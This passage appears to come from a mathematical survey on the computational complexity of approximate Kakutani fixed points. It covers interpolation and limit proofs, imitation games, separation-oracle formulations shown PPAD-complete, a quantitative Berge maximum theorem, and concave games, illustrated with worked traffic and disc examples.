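2. For each grid point v, let y(v) be the point of F(v) that the algorithm returns. The algorithm must return the same point every time, since the End-of-Line circuits will evaluate v more than once.
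3. Let g be the map that equals y(v) at every grid point and is linear on each small simplex.
4. Find a point x with |g(x) − x| ≤ ε.

Step 3 can find the simplex containing x from the coordinates of x, without a table of all the simplices. Suppose h = 0.1 and x = (0.37, 0.52). The lowest corner of the square around x is (0.3, 0.5), and x lies 0.7 of the way across the square in the first coordinate and 0.2 in the second. Kuhn's walk raises the coordinate with the larger fraction first, so the simplex has corners (0.3, 0.5), (0.4, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.6). Their weights are 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 and 0.2, and g(x) is the weighted average of the image points selected at these corners. In d dimensions this takes d + 1 grid values. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong compare this with interpolation from all the corners of a small cube, which would take 2ᵈ.

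Step 4 is a Brouwer problem of the kind the previous section placed in PPAD. Moving one grid step changes each coordinate of g by at most 1, so g is Lipschitz with constant λ = d/h. This constant has polynomially many digits as long as h does.

The result is a point x, grid points v₀, …, v_d that are each within h of x, and weights w₀, …, w_d for which the average Σwᵢy(vᵢ) is within ε of x. Anyone can check this by recomputing the d + 1 image points y(vᵢ), without knowing anything else about F.

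### The limit gives Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani proved his theorem by applying this construction to finer and finer subdivisions of a simplex. On the k-th subdivision, he chose an arbitrary image point at every corner, interpolated between these points, and used Brouwer's theorem to get an exact fixed point xₖ of the interpolated map. This fixed point is a weighted average of the image points y₀ₖ, …, y_dₖ chosen at the corners v₀ₖ, …, v_dₖ of the small simplex containing xₖ.

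All these points and weights lie in bounded closed sets, so they all converge along some subsequence. Let x be the limit of the xₖ, yᵢ the limit of the yᵢₖ, and wᵢ the limit of the weights. The simplices shrink, so their corners also converge to x. The graph of F is closed, so every yᵢ belongs to F(x). The average Σwᵢyᵢ equals x, and it belongs to F(x) because F(x) is convex.

Each of the two altered traffic maps from the first section breaks one of these steps. If F(x) is only {0, 1} at the jump, the average falls outside F(x), and if F(x) is only {1}, one of the yᵢ is already outside it.

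Gourdel and colleagues use overlapping balls of radius r instead of simplices. They choose one image point per ball and average these points with continuous weights. This gives a continuous map whose value at x is a weighted average of image points of inputs within r of x. By Carathéodory's theorem, this average can be written using at most d + 1 of those image points, however many balls overlap at x, and the limit argument needs a fixed bound of this kind.

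Choosing a convergent subsequence gives no rate of convergence, just as in the usual proof of Brouwer's theorem. Hendtlass (2016), in *Kakutani's Fixed Point Theorem in Constructive Mathematics*, asks how much of the proof still works if every existence proof has to contain a method of construction. He says that using the interpolated maps to get points that nearly belong to their own image sets under F requires a way to quantify how fast the maps approach F, which upper semicontinuity alone doesn't supply.

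### A map that jumps at 1/3

For the traffic map with h = 0.1, the grid points 0.3 and 0.4 lie on either side of the map's fixed point, 1/3, and their image points are 1 and 0. Between these grid points, g(x) = 4 − 10x, which has the fixed point 4/11 ≈ 0.364. When h is a power of 1/10, the fixed point of g lies h/(3(1 + h)) above 1/3.

| h | Neighbouring grid points | Fixed point x of g | Distance from x to 1/3 | Distance from x to F(x) |
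|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.36364 | 0.030 | 0.364 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 and 0.34 | 0.33663 | 0.0033 | 0.337 |
| 0.001 | 0.333 and 0.334 | 0.33367 | 0.00033 | 0.334 |

The distance in the last column never falls below 1/3. If x is above 1/3, then F(x) = {0} and the distance is x, which is more than 1/3. If x is below 1/3, then F(x) = {1} and the distance is 1 − x, which is more than 2/3. The distance is smaller only at x = 1/3, which is not on any decimal grid.

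An approximate Kakutani fixed point can therefore mean two things:

- **Near the graph:** there are a point x′ within ε of x and a point y′ in F(x′) that is also within ε of x. Equivalently, the pair (x, x) lies within ε of the graph of F.
- **Near its own image set:** some point of F(x) lies within ε of x.

The second property implies the first, by taking x′ = x. In the example, x has the first property, because the graph contains the whole vertical segment above 1/3, but it lacks the second. A continuous single-valued map hardly moves a point that is close enough to a true fixed point. This can fail for set-valued maps, as 0.33367 is within 0.0004 of the true fixed point but none of the points in its image is close to it.

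The point 0.33663 is still a good approximate equilibrium. Road A takes about 0.673 hours and road B about 0.663, so a driver on A would save only 36 seconds by switching. The best-response map sends everyone to B even for this small a difference. The housing market in the previous section has the same kind of solution, in which each agent accepts the assigned house at some prices close to the final ones.

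### When the stronger guarantee is available

For every map that satisfies Kakutani's hypotheses, selection and interpolation give closeness to the graph in the limit, but a particular grid may be too coarse. Let N be a multiple of 4, and let F send (x₁, x₂) to the point at angle 180·N·x₁ degrees on the circle of radius 1/4 around the centre of the unit square. On a grid with spacing 1/N, the image points of neighbouring columns are opposite each other, at (3/4, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/2). The interpolated map has a fixed point at distance 1/(2N + 4) from the centre, but every value of F is at distance 1/4 from the centre.

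So even the weaker guarantee requires a known bound on how F changes. Hendtlass calls a map *approximable* if for every ε there is a δ such that, whenever two points of the graph have inputs less than δ apart, the segment between them stays within ε of the graph. The traffic map satisfies this with δ = ε. Applying the condition repeatedly extends it to averages of more than two points.

No method can obtain the stronger guarantee for every upper semicontinuous map. If the jump is at 1/√2 instead of 1/3, the only solution is irrational, and every rational x is more than 0.29 away from F(x). A total search problem that requires x to be close to F(x) must therefore restrict F.

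One restriction is a Lipschitz bound on the sets. The *Hausdorff distance* between two closed, bounded sets is the smallest r such that every point of either set is within r of the other. Suppose that F(x) and F(x′) are within Hausdorff distance L|x − x′| for all x and x′, and that x is within ε of a weighted average Σwᵢy(vᵢ) of image points, with every vᵢ within h of x. For each i, some point zᵢ of F(x) lies within Lh of y(vᵢ). The average Σwᵢzᵢ belongs to F(x) by convexity and lies within Lh + ε of x. A grid with h = ε/L therefore puts x within 2ε of F(x), whichever image points the algorithm selected. The traffic map has no such L because F jumps from {1} to {0}, two sets at distance 1, across an arbitrarily short interval.

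It would be more direct to send each x to the nearest point of F(x), since the fixed points of that map are exactly the Kakutani fixed points. But the nearest point can move much further than the set does. For example, the point nearest the origin on the segment from (−0.01, 1) to (0.01, 1) is the midpoint. If the right end drops by 0.0001 and the left end rises by 0.0001, the nearest point moves almost to the right end, about a hundred times as far as the ends moved. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong show that this square-root loss is the worst possible for convex sets. On a bounded domain, the nearest-point map of a Hausdorff–Lipschitz F moves by at most a constant times the square root of the change in x. This only doubles the number of digits of accuracy needed, but a proof that treats the nearest-point map as Lipschitz has a gap.

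The other restriction allows jumps but requires us to know where they are. If we know that the traffic map changes only at multiples of 1/3, we can take x = 0.33367 from the table and move it to x′ = 1/3. F(1/3) contains the image sets on both sides of the jump and their averages, so x belongs to F(x′). Since x′ is within 0.0004 of x, it is within 0.0004 of its own image set. In higher dimensions, F may change only across hyperplanes with known equations. On a sufficiently fine grid, the hyperplanes that pass very close to x share a point near x, which can serve as x′.

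Othman and colleagues also use a known grid to select an image point. They round prices to a grid so fine that, for each grid point p, every hyperplane either passes through p or stays at least a known distance from it. They then move half that distance from p, in a direction that takes them off every hyperplane through p. Demand at the new prices is unambiguous, and the price adjustment it implies is a point of F(p).

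### A proof through imitation games

*From Imitation Games to Kakutani* (McLennan and Tourky, 2005) proves Kakutani's theorem without using Brouwer's theorem or a triangulation. The proof uses *imitation games*, in which two players have the same list of strategies. The first player, the mover, has arbitrary payoffs, and the second, the imitator, wants only to match the mover's strategy.

The proof builds a sequence x₁, x₂, …, starting anywhere, and pairs each xᵢ with an arbitrary point yᵢ in F(xᵢ). After m rounds, the mover and the imitator play a game in which each chooses a number from 1 to m. The mover gets −‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² for choosing i when the imitator chooses j. The next point is xₘ₊₁ = Σρⱼyⱼ, where ρⱼ is the probability that the imitator chooses j in an equilibrium of this game.

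The mover's expected payoff from i works out to −‖xᵢ − xₘ₊₁‖² minus a term that doesn't depend on i. The mover therefore uses only the earlier points nearest to xₘ₊₁, and the imitator uses only strategies that the mover uses. So xₘ₊₁ is an average of image points of the earlier points nearest to it. The sequence has a limit point, and along a subsequence converging to it, these nearest points converge to it too. The proof then follows from upper semicontinuity and convexity, much as in Kakutani's argument.

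For the traffic map with x₁ = 0, the procedure repeatedly halves an interval around 1/3, producing 0, 1, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8, 5/16, 11/32, and so on. Each point after the first two is the midpoint between the closest earlier points on either side of 1/3. None of these points is near its own image set, so this proof does not remove the distinction between the two guarantees.

Each round needs an equilibrium of a two-player game, which the Lemke–Howson algorithm computes by following a path along the edges of polytopes. In an imitation game, half of the algorithm's steps are predictable, and skipping them gives a simpler path-following method, which Lemke published in 1965. The existence proof is again a parity argument, because without an equilibrium the path would have exactly one end.

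McLennan and Tourky report that the method often needs only a few rounds in practice, but their theorem gives no polynomial bound on the number of rounds. The general guarantee that two points must eventually lie close together allows exponentially many. The interpolation argument is more useful for proving membership because it encodes the whole search as one End-of-Line instance. Imitation games are also useful for hardness proofs, since finding an equilibrium of one is as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) uses them as a step in its reduction to two-player games.

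## Image sets described by separation oracles

To find a point x close to its own image set F(x), an algorithm has to find points of F(x) and measure the distance from x to F(x). Both tasks are easy if the input lists the corners of every image set, as in Papadimitriou's 1994 problem. But many games and markets produce image sets with curved boundaries. Suppose a player who answers x with y gets a payoff of 1 − ‖y − m(x)‖², where m(x) is the ideal answer and ‖·‖ is Euclidean length. All distances from here on are Euclidean. The answers whose payoff is within ε of the best form a ball of radius √ε around m(x). *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) gives another example, games in which players may switch only to strategies that are statistically close to their current ones.

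A list of linear inequalities cannot describe a curved set either. Even for sets with flat faces, the list of corners can be exponentially longer than the list of inequalities, or the reverse. The 100-dimensional cube from the previous section has 2¹⁰⁰ corners but only 200 faces. The smallest convex set containing the 200 points at distance 1 from the origin along the coordinate axes has those points as its corners and has 2¹⁰⁰ faces.

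Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022, revised 2023) describe F with a circuit that answers queries about individual points, rather than with lists. They prove that finding an approximate Kakutani fixed point is PPAD-complete in this setting.

### Strong and weak oracles

A *strong separation oracle* for a closed convex set K takes a point z and either reports that z belongs to K or returns a nonzero vector a with ⟨a, y⟩ ≤ ⟨a, z⟩ for every y in K. In the second case, K lies on one side of the hyperplane through z perpendicular to a. If K is a disc with centre c and z lies outside it, the oracle can return z − c. If K consists of the points with g(y) ≤ 0 for a smooth convex function g, the oracle can return the gradient of g at z, since g never falls below its tangent plane at z. For a set-valued map F, a single circuit takes x and z as input and acts as a separation oracle for F(x).

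Exact answers are sometimes too much to ask. The function y + 2/y has its minimum over y ≥ 1 at √2, so the set of minimisers is a single point that no rational z can hit. A *weak separation oracle* therefore also takes a tolerance δ > 0. Call a point of K *δ-deep* if the whole ball of radius δ around it lies in K. The weak oracle either reports that z is within δ of K or returns a vector a, scaled so that its largest entry has size 1, with

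⟨a, y − z⟩ ≤ δ for every δ-deep point y of K.

Near the boundary of K, both answers can be correct.

The entries of the vector a must have polynomially many digits, because exponentially long vectors, even if correct, would slow down every algorithm that used the oracle. Papadimitriou and colleagues define F(x) as the intersection of the half-spaces that a circuit returns, so F(x) is always convex and its convexity needs no separate check. If the half-spaces have no point in common, F(x) is empty.

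### Two conditions on the map

The first condition is the Lipschitz bound on the sets from the previous section. F is *L-Hausdorff Lipschitz* if the Hausdorff distance between F(x) and F(x′) is at most L‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′. The condition determines how fine a grid the proof needs.

The second condition is that every F(x) contains a ball of radius η > 0. Without it, no algorithm could determine when to stop searching for a point of F(x). If F(x) is the single point 1/√2, a strong oracle correctly answers every rational query with "too high" or "too low", but any finite number of answers leaves a short interval of candidates. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers whether the set is one point or a tiny interval. Papadimitriou and colleagues call F *well-conditioned* if it meets both conditions and its values are closed convex subsets of the cube [0, 1]ᵈ. The input gives L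 and η in binary, so L may be exponentially large and η exponentially small.

One map that qualifies sends each point x of the unit square to the disc F(x) of radius 0.1 around a point R(x). To get R(x), x is rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise around the centre of the square and then moved a fifth of the way towards that centre. All the discs fit inside the square. The Hausdorff distance between two discs of equal radius is the distance between their centres, and R multiplies distances by 0.8, so L = 0.8. The other constant is η = 0.1. The oracle only has to compute R(x) and compare ‖z − R(x)‖ with 0.1. The Kakutani fixed points of F are the points within about 0.078 of the centre of the square.

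### The search problem

The input consists of a circuit for the weak oracle, the numbers L and η, and an accuracy α. Let proj(q, F(p)) be the point that a fixed algorithm, described below, returns when it looks for the point of F(p) nearest to q with tolerance ε. A solution is any of the following:

- **An approximate fixed point:** points x and z with ‖x − z‖ ≤ α, where z belongs to F(x) up to the tolerance of the oracle.
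- **A set that is too small:** a point x for which F(x) has at most the volume of a ball of radius η.
- **A jump:** points p and q and a tolerance ε such that, for w = proj(q, F(q)) and z = proj(w, F(p)), the distance ‖z − w‖ exceeds L‖p − q‖ + Cε. The constant C depends on d and η and allows for the algorithm's errors.

In the last case, w is in F(q), so the Lipschitz condition requires F(p) to contain a point within L‖p − q‖ of w. The nearest point the algorithm can find is z, which is too far away.

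A circuit in the input might describe sets that are empty or that jump, and then there may be no approximate fixed point. The last two outputs give such an input a solution, just as pairs of points that break the Lipschitz bound do in General-Brouwer. Excluding bad inputs in advance is not practical, because even for two given sets, computing the Hausdorff distance involves maximising a convex function over a convex set, which is NP-hard in general. The jump output avoids this computation by testing one point of one set. There is also no need to compute the volume of F(x) exactly, because a failed run of the projection algorithm shows that the volume is too small.

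A set can pass the volume test without containing the promised ball. A rectangle of length 1 and width 0.01, for example, has a larger area than a disc of radius 0.05 but contains no disc of radius above 0.005. This only affects the accuracy the proof needs, because any convex subset of the cube with volume V contains a ball of radius at least V/(2d). A set that passes the test therefore still contains a ball whose radius has polynomially many digits.

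Some researchers prefer to promise that the conditions hold. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024) do so in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* because checking a violation may be harder than solving the original problem, and because violation outputs complicate statements and proofs. Strictly speaking, a problem with such a promise is total only on inputs that satisfy it.

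Papadimitriou and colleagues also define a version for strong oracles, which does not require each F(x) to contain a ball. But a solver may then return any x for which F(x) has no ε-deep point. If every F(x) is a single point, every x is a valid answer, so the solver need not find a fixed point. They note that this answer can be restricted to x for which F(x) is empty when F(x) has a short exact description, as a polytope does.

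### Approximate projections

The proof uses the ellipsoid method to find the point of F(x) nearest to a given point q. In one dimension the method is repeated halving of an interval. In d dimensions it works as follows:

1. Start with an ellipsoid that contains the cube, and ask the oracle about its centre c.
2. If the oracle returns a vector a, keep the part of the ellipsoid where ⟨a, y − c⟩ ≤ δ.
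3. If the oracle reports that c is within δ of F(x), record c and keep the part where ⟨c − q, y − c⟩ ≤ δ. This part includes every point that is closer to q than c is.
4. Enclose what remains in a new, smaller ellipsoid and repeat.

The ellipsoid's volume shrinks by at least a fixed factor about every d steps. The method therefore stops after roughly d² log(d/r) steps, where r is the radius of a small ball of good answers, and returns the best centre it recorded. If the volume falls below that of a ball of radius η before any centre comes close to F(x), the run is evidence that F(x) is too small.

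This is a standard method, but Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee is not enough. It promises a point z within ε of F(x) such that

‖z − q‖² ≤ ‖y − q‖² + ε for every ε-deep point y of F(x).

The output may lie slightly outside F(x), while the comparison covers only points deep inside it. For example, if F(x) is a triangular sliver with length 1 and a base of width 0.001, no point within 0.2 of its tip is 0.0001-deep. If q lies just beyond the tip, its exact projection is the tip, but with ε = 0.0001 the guarantee allows an output almost 0.2 from the tip.

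The ball of radius η limits this error. Suppose we move from any point of F(x) a fraction ε/η of the way towards the centre of the ball. Since F(x) is convex, it contains the ball of radius ε around the new point, so the new point is ε-deep. No two points of the cube are more than √d apart, so every point of F(x) is within √d·ε/η of an ε-deep point. In the sliver, η is less than 0.0005, which is why the error can be so large.

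A second loss occurs because a point whose distance from q is almost minimal can still be some way from the nearest point. Let F(x) be the lower half of the unit square and q = (1/2, 1). The nearest point is (1/2, 1/2), at squared distance 0.25. The point (0.51, 0.5) has squared distance 0.2501, so it is acceptable for ε = 0.0001, but it is 0.01, or √ε, away from the nearest point. Papadimitriou and colleagues state an error bound proportional to ε, but only a bound proportional to √ε follows from the guarantee. More exactly, the computed point is within a constant times √(dε/η) of the exact projection. Running the method with ε² in place of ε restores an error bound proportional to ε and only doubles the number of digits.

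The reduction also compares projections onto different sets at neighbouring grid points, so it must bound how errors in one projection affect the next. In the summary of their 2023 conference version, Papadimitriou and colleagues call this tolerance of inaccurate projections a core part of the proof.

### From projections to a fixed point

Let P(v) be the point of F(v) nearest to v, and let G(v) = P(v) − v. The reduction cuts the cube into small simplices with Kuhn's triangulation and gives each grid point v a Sperner colour from 0 to d. If G(v) has a negative coordinate, the colour is the index of the first one. Otherwise, the colour is the index of a coordinate of v that equals 1, or 0 if there is none. Sperner's boundary conditions hold if P(v) is in the cube, and the ellipsoid method ensures this by using the cube's faces as exact cuts.

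In the disc example, let v = (0.7, 0.5). Then R(v) = (0.5, 0.66), and the nearest point of the disc is P(v) ≈ (0.578, 0.598). G(v) is about (−0.122, 0.098), so v has colour 1.

A solution to the End-of-Line instance gives a simplex with all d + 1 colours. To show that its corners are near their own image sets, we need to bound how much P can change between two corners. Let v and u be corners at distance at most ξ. Let a = P(v) and b = P(u), let c be the point of F(v) nearest to b, and let c′ be the point of F(u) nearest to a.

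1. By the Lipschitz condition, ‖c − b‖ and ‖c′ − a‖ are at most Lξ.
2. Since b is the point of F(u) nearest to u, ‖u − b‖ ≤ ‖u − c′‖ ≤ ξ + ‖v − a‖ + Lξ.
3. Hence ‖v − c‖ ≤ ξ + ‖u − b‖ + Lξ ≤ ‖v − a‖ + 2s, where s = (L + 1)ξ.
4. F(v) is convex and a is its nearest point to v, so the triangle with corners v, a and c has an angle of at least 90 degrees at a. Therefore ‖a − c‖² ≤ ‖v − c‖² − ‖v − a‖² ≤ 2s · 2√d.

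Together, steps 1 and 4 give

‖P(v) − P(u)‖ ≤ Lξ + 2d^(1/4)√s.

Papadimitriou and colleagues get a similar bound from Apollonius's theorem about the medians of a triangle. The square root is the loss in the nearest-point map described in the previous section.

Now let v⁰ be the corner with colour 0 and vⁱ the corner with colour i. The i-th coordinate of G is at least 0 at v⁰ and at most 0 at vⁱ, so its value at v⁰ is no larger than the difference between the two. That difference is at most ξ plus the distance P moves, which is at most s + 2d^(1/4)√s. This holds for all d coordinates, so

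‖P(v⁰) − v⁰‖ ≤ √d (s + 2d^(1/4)√s).

If s is small enough, v⁰ is within α of F(v⁰). For small α, about 4d²(L + 1)/α² grid steps along each side of the cube are enough. For the disc map and α = 0.001, this is about 29 million steps, so each coordinate takes 25 bits. The number of steps grows as 1/α², rather than as 1/α for a Lipschitz single-valued map. If each computed projection is within τ of the exact one, s increases by a constant times τ, so τ must be small compared with α².

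The calculation uses the Lipschitz condition only in step 1, at the points a and b. The reduction can test the condition there by projecting each corner's computed point onto the image set of every other corner. If a test fails, the points involved form a jump output. If all the tests pass, v⁰ is an approximate fixed point whether or not F satisfies the condition elsewhere, so the reduction never has to decide whether F is well-conditioned.

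The same proof works with a finer grid if the Hausdorff distance is at most L‖x − x′‖^q for some fixed power q between 0 and 1. The applications to games and markets use q = 1/2.

### The converse reduction from Brouwer

To prove that the problem is also PPAD-hard, Papadimitriou and colleagues start with an L-Lipschitz map M from the cube to itself and the task of finding a point that M moves by at most γ. They let F(x) be the ball of radius γ/2 around M(x). The Hausdorff distance between two such balls equals the distance between their centres, so F has the same Lipschitz constant as M. If x is within γ/2 of F(x), then M moves x by at most γ.

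If M(x) is close to the boundary, however, part of the ball lies outside the cube. A small change fixes this. Let ρ = γ/(4√d), clip every coordinate of M(x) to the interval from ρ to 1 − ρ, and use a ball of radius ρ around the result. Clipping never increases the distance between two points, and it moves M(x) by at most √d·ρ = γ/4. A point x within γ/2 of the new F(x) therefore satisfies

‖x − M(x)‖ ≤ γ/2 + ρ + γ/4 ≤ γ.

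These instances have no violations, so the solver cannot return one instead of a solution. M is Lipschitz if it is built from gates that only add, subtract, take maxima and minima, and multiply by constants. The Lipschitz constant of such a circuit is at most exponential in the square of its size.

The reduction keeps the dimension d and the Lipschitz constant L, so hardness results for Brouwer carry over. Papadimitriou and colleagues cite hardness for d = 2. For high dimensions, *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) cites Rubinstein's 2016 result that the Brouwer problem remains PPAD-hard even when L and the permitted error are constants that do not depend on d.

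### A map that fails the conditions

The traffic map from the previous section violates both conditions. Its image sets are single points except at x = 1/3, where they jump. Thickening the sets fixes only the first problem. Suppose F(x) is [0.8, 1] for x < 1/3, [0, 1] at x = 1/3, and [0, 0.2] for x > 1/3. Every image set then contains an interval of radius 0.1, but the sets still jump at x = 1/3.

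Suppose the input gives L = 10 as the Lipschitz constant. Take q = 0.34 and p = 0.33. The point of F(q) nearest to q is w = 0.2, and the point of F(p) nearest to w is z = 0.8. The distance between w and z is 0.6, but the Lipschitz condition allows only 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. A solver may return these four numbers instead of the fixed point 1/3. A larger L can be violated in the same way by choosing p and q closer together.

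This map satisfies all the hypotheses of Kakutani's theorem, so it has a fixed point even when the output is a violation. The violation shows only that F is outside the smaller class of maps for which the search problem guarantees an approximate fixed point. To use the PPAD result for an equilibrium problem whose map jumps, one has to replace that map with one that changes gradually and check that the new map's approximate fixed points are still approximate equilibria.

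Relaxing the constraints that define F(x) can make the map Hausdorff Lipschitz and give every image set an interior. For example, let F(x) be the set of y in [0, 1] with xy ≤ 0. Then F(0) is the whole interval [0, 1], but F(x) is {0} for x > 0. If we relax the constraint to xy ≤ ν for a small ν > 0, the set becomes [0, 1] for x ≤ ν and [0, ν/x] for x > ν. The new map is Hausdorff Lipschitz with L = 1/ν, and each image set contains an interval of radius ν/2. Both numbers have polynomially many digits whenever ν does.

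Bernasconi and colleagues use a relaxation of this kind for *quasi-variational inequalities*. Given a map V and a set Q(x) of permitted points that depends on x, the problem is to find a point x in Q(x) with ⟨V(x), y − x⟩ ≥ 0 for every y in Q(x). Kapron and Samieefar had independently placed such problems in PPAD by extending the oracle method, but they assume that Q is Hausdorff Lipschitz. Bernasconi and colleagues consider sets defined by linear inequalities whose coefficients vary continuously with x, and these sets can still jump, as in the example. Some of their problems have no solution, but an arbitrarily small relaxation guarantees one, and they prove that finding an approximate solution to the relaxed problem is in PPAD.

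## From optimising players to a usable map: concave games and markets

In most equilibrium definitions, every player or buyer makes the best available choice given what everyone else does. An existence proof by Kakutani's theorem therefore has to show that the best choices form an upper semicontinuous map. Economists usually prove this using a theorem of Claude Berge.

**Berge's maximum theorem.** Let f(a, b) be continuous, and for each a let g(a) be a nonempty, compact set of permitted choices that varies continuously with a. Let g\*(a) be the set of choices b in g(a) that maximise f(a, b). Then the maximum value f\*(a) is continuous, and g\* is upper semicontinuous with nonempty, compact values.

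If f is also concave in b and every g(a) is convex, then an average of two best choices is a best choice, so g\*(a) is convex and Kakutani's theorem applies.

The permitted sets must not suddenly grow at a single point. Suppose a woman owns one kilo of tea, has room for ten, has no other income and wants only tea. She demands 1 kilo at any positive price, because she can afford only the kilo she has, but 10 kilos at price 0. Her demand stays at 1 as the price approaches 0, but 1 is not a best choice at price 0, so the graph of her demand is not closed.

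The computational version of Kakutani's theorem requires a numerical bound on how fast the image sets change, and Berge's theorem does not give one even when all its hypotheses hold. In the traffic example, the best response to a share x on road A is the y in [0, 1] that maximises y(1 − 3x). The permitted set is fixed and the objective is a polynomial, but the best response still jumps from 1 to 0 at x = 1/3.

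### A version of Berge's theorem with numbers

The jump occurs because the objective is flat at x = 1/3, where every y is equally good. Strong concavity rules out this flatness. A function is *μ-strongly concave* in b if it remains concave after we add (μ/2)‖b‖². If b\* maximises such a function over a convex set, moving from b\* to any other point b in the set lowers the value by at least (μ/2)‖b − b\*‖².

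**Robust Berge theorem** (Papadimitriou and colleagues). Suppose f is L-Lipschitz in a and b together and μ-strongly concave in b, and g is L′-Hausdorff Lipschitz with nonempty, compact, convex values. Then each a has exactly one best choice g\*(a), the maximum value is Lipschitz with constant L(1 + L′), and for any a and a′ at distance δ

‖g\*(a) − g\*(a′)‖ ≤ L′δ + 2√(L(1 + L′)δ/μ).

Their constant in front of the square root is twice as large, but the following argument gives the smaller one. It starts with one dimension and a fixed interval of choices. Changing a by δ changes every value of f by at most Lδ. Before the change, the new best choice b′ was therefore at most 2Lδ worse than the old best choice b\*. Strong concavity gives (μ/2)(b′ − b\*)² ≤ 2Lδ, so |b′ − b\*| ≤ 2√(Lδ/μ).

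If the permitted set also changes with a, b′ may lie outside g(a). But g(a) contains a point c within L′δ of b′, and f(a, c) is at most 2L(1 + L′)δ below the maximum at a. The same argument bounds the distance from c to b\*, and adding the distance from b′ to c gives the formula. This step does not depend on the dimension.

The square root is necessary in general. On the unit square, let

f(a, b) = −b² + 2 min(b√a, a).

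This function is Lipschitz and 2-strongly concave in b. Its maximiser is b = √a, so changing a from 0 to 0.0001 moves the maximiser by 0.01. The nearest-point map from the earlier sections, which has the same square-root loss, is the special case f(a, b) = −‖b − a‖²/2 with g(a) = F(a).

### What a quadratic penalty costs

Most payoffs are not strongly concave. In a finite game, for example, a player's expected payoff is linear in the player's own probabilities. Subtracting γ‖b‖² from the objective, for a small γ > 0, makes any concave function 2γ-strongly concave. If every permitted choice has norm at most D, the best choice under the penalty is at most γD² worse than the best choice without it.

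With the penalty, the best response in the traffic example is (1 − 3x)/(2γ), cut off at 0 and 1. The vertical drop becomes a slope, and the fixed point moves from 1/3 to 1/(3 + 2γ).

| γ | Steepest slope of the map | Fixed point | Time a driver on B would save by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | 0.3125 | 225 seconds |
| 0.01 | 150 | 0.3311 | 24 seconds |
| 0.001 | 1,500 | 0.3331 | 2.4 seconds |

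Each extra digit of accuracy makes the map ten times as steep, which adds only one digit to its Lipschitz constant.

Roughgarden's regularised best response penalises distance from the current strategy. That penalty vanishes at a fixed point, so it doesn't shift the equilibrium and need not be small. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead use the penalty γ‖y‖² and let γ shrink with the target accuracy.

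### Concave games

In a *concave game*, player i chooses a vector xᵢ of kᵢ numbers between −1 and 1, and the players choose d numbers in total. Player i's payoff uᵢ(x) is continuous, and concave in xᵢ when the other players' choices x₋ᵢ are fixed. Gerard Debreu in 1952 and J. Ben Rosen in 1965 proved that such games have equilibria. In Rosen's version, the players' joint choice x must lie in a convex set S, and player i may switch to yᵢ only if (yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) is still in S.

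For example, suppose two firms share a cable with a capacity of 1, so x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, and each firm's payoff is its own use. If each firm uses 0.2 and they respond separately, both will choose 0.8 and overload the cable. When players respond separately, each player's permitted set also changes with the other's choice, sometimes very quickly. If S is the unit disc and player 2's choice changes from 1 to 0.9998, player 1's permitted interval grows from a single point to a length of 0.04.

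The proof avoids both problems by choosing all the responses together. It maximises

φ(x, y) = Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) − γ‖y‖²

over all y in S. The permitted set is now fixed, so L′ = 0. Suppose that x itself maximises φ(x, ·), and that player i considers a permitted switch to yᵢ. Compare x with the joint choice (yᵢ; x₋ᵢ), which is also in S. The two differ only in player i's part, so all the other players' terms cancel, and

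uᵢ(yᵢ; x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x) ≤ γ(‖yᵢ‖² − ‖xᵢ‖²) ≤ γkᵢ.

With γ = ε/d, x is an ε-approximate equilibrium. However, some equilibria are not fixed points of this map. For example, in the cable game every split of the full capacity is an equilibrium, but the penalised map always returns the equal split.

An algorithm cannot compute the exact maximiser, and the Kakutani problem with weak separation oracles requires image sets that contain a small ball. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore let F(x) be a set of near-maximisers. It contains every y within η of S for which φ(x, y) is at most σ below the maximum over points of S at least η from its boundary. The ellipsoid method estimates that maximum, and gradients of φ give the separating hyperplanes.

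Suppose φ is G-Lipschitz, and S has diameter D and contains a ball of radius r. The following calculation shows that F meets the requirements.

1. Around the best η-deep point, F(x) contains a ball of radius min{η, σ/G}, because φ falls by at most σ within that distance.
2. Let h(x) be the exact maximiser over all points within η of S. Every such point is within (1 + D/r)η of an η-deep point, so every member of F(x) is at most s = σ + G(1 + D/r)η below the maximum. By strong concavity, it is within √(s/γ) of h(x).
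3. The robust theorem with μ = 2γ and L′ = 0 shows that h moves by at most √(2Gδ/γ) when x moves by δ.

The Hausdorff distance between F(x) and F(x′) is therefore at most

√(2Gδ/γ) + 2√(s/γ).

The second term does not shrink with δ, so σ and η must be small enough to make it negligible. The printed proof uses the same ε for σ and for the final error. With γ = ε/d, that makes the second term at least 2√d, the diameter of the cube, so the bound is useless. Choosing σ and η of order ε³ fixes this when d, G and D/r are constants. In general, polynomially many digits still suffice for σ and η.

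A solution to the Kakutani problem is a point x with some z in F(x) at distance at most α. Since φ(x, x) ≥ φ(x, z) − Gα, no player can gain more than σ + Gα + γkᵢ by switching to an η-deep point of S. The point x may lie up to η + α outside S. With a strong oracle for S, Papadimitriou and colleagues can drop η and obtain an ordinary ε-approximate equilibrium. If the circuits for the payoffs are not Lipschitz, or S is too small, a solver may return evidence of that instead. It may also return evidence that a payoff is not concave, but only if the input gives the payoffs explicitly, for instance as polynomials; otherwise concavity is a promise on the input.

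Strong concavity makes every best response unique, but it doesn't make equilibria easy to find. Papadimitriou and colleagues show this with a two-player game whose payoffs are u₁ = 2 − ‖x₁ − M(x₂)‖² and u₂ = 2 − ‖x₂ − x₁‖². Player 1's best response is M(x₂) and player 2's is x₁, so an equilibrium is a fixed point of M. Finding an ε-approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when M consists of polynomials of constant degree and ε is a constant. Papadimitriou and colleagues leave open the complexity of a special class of games for which Rosen proved that the equilibrium is unique.

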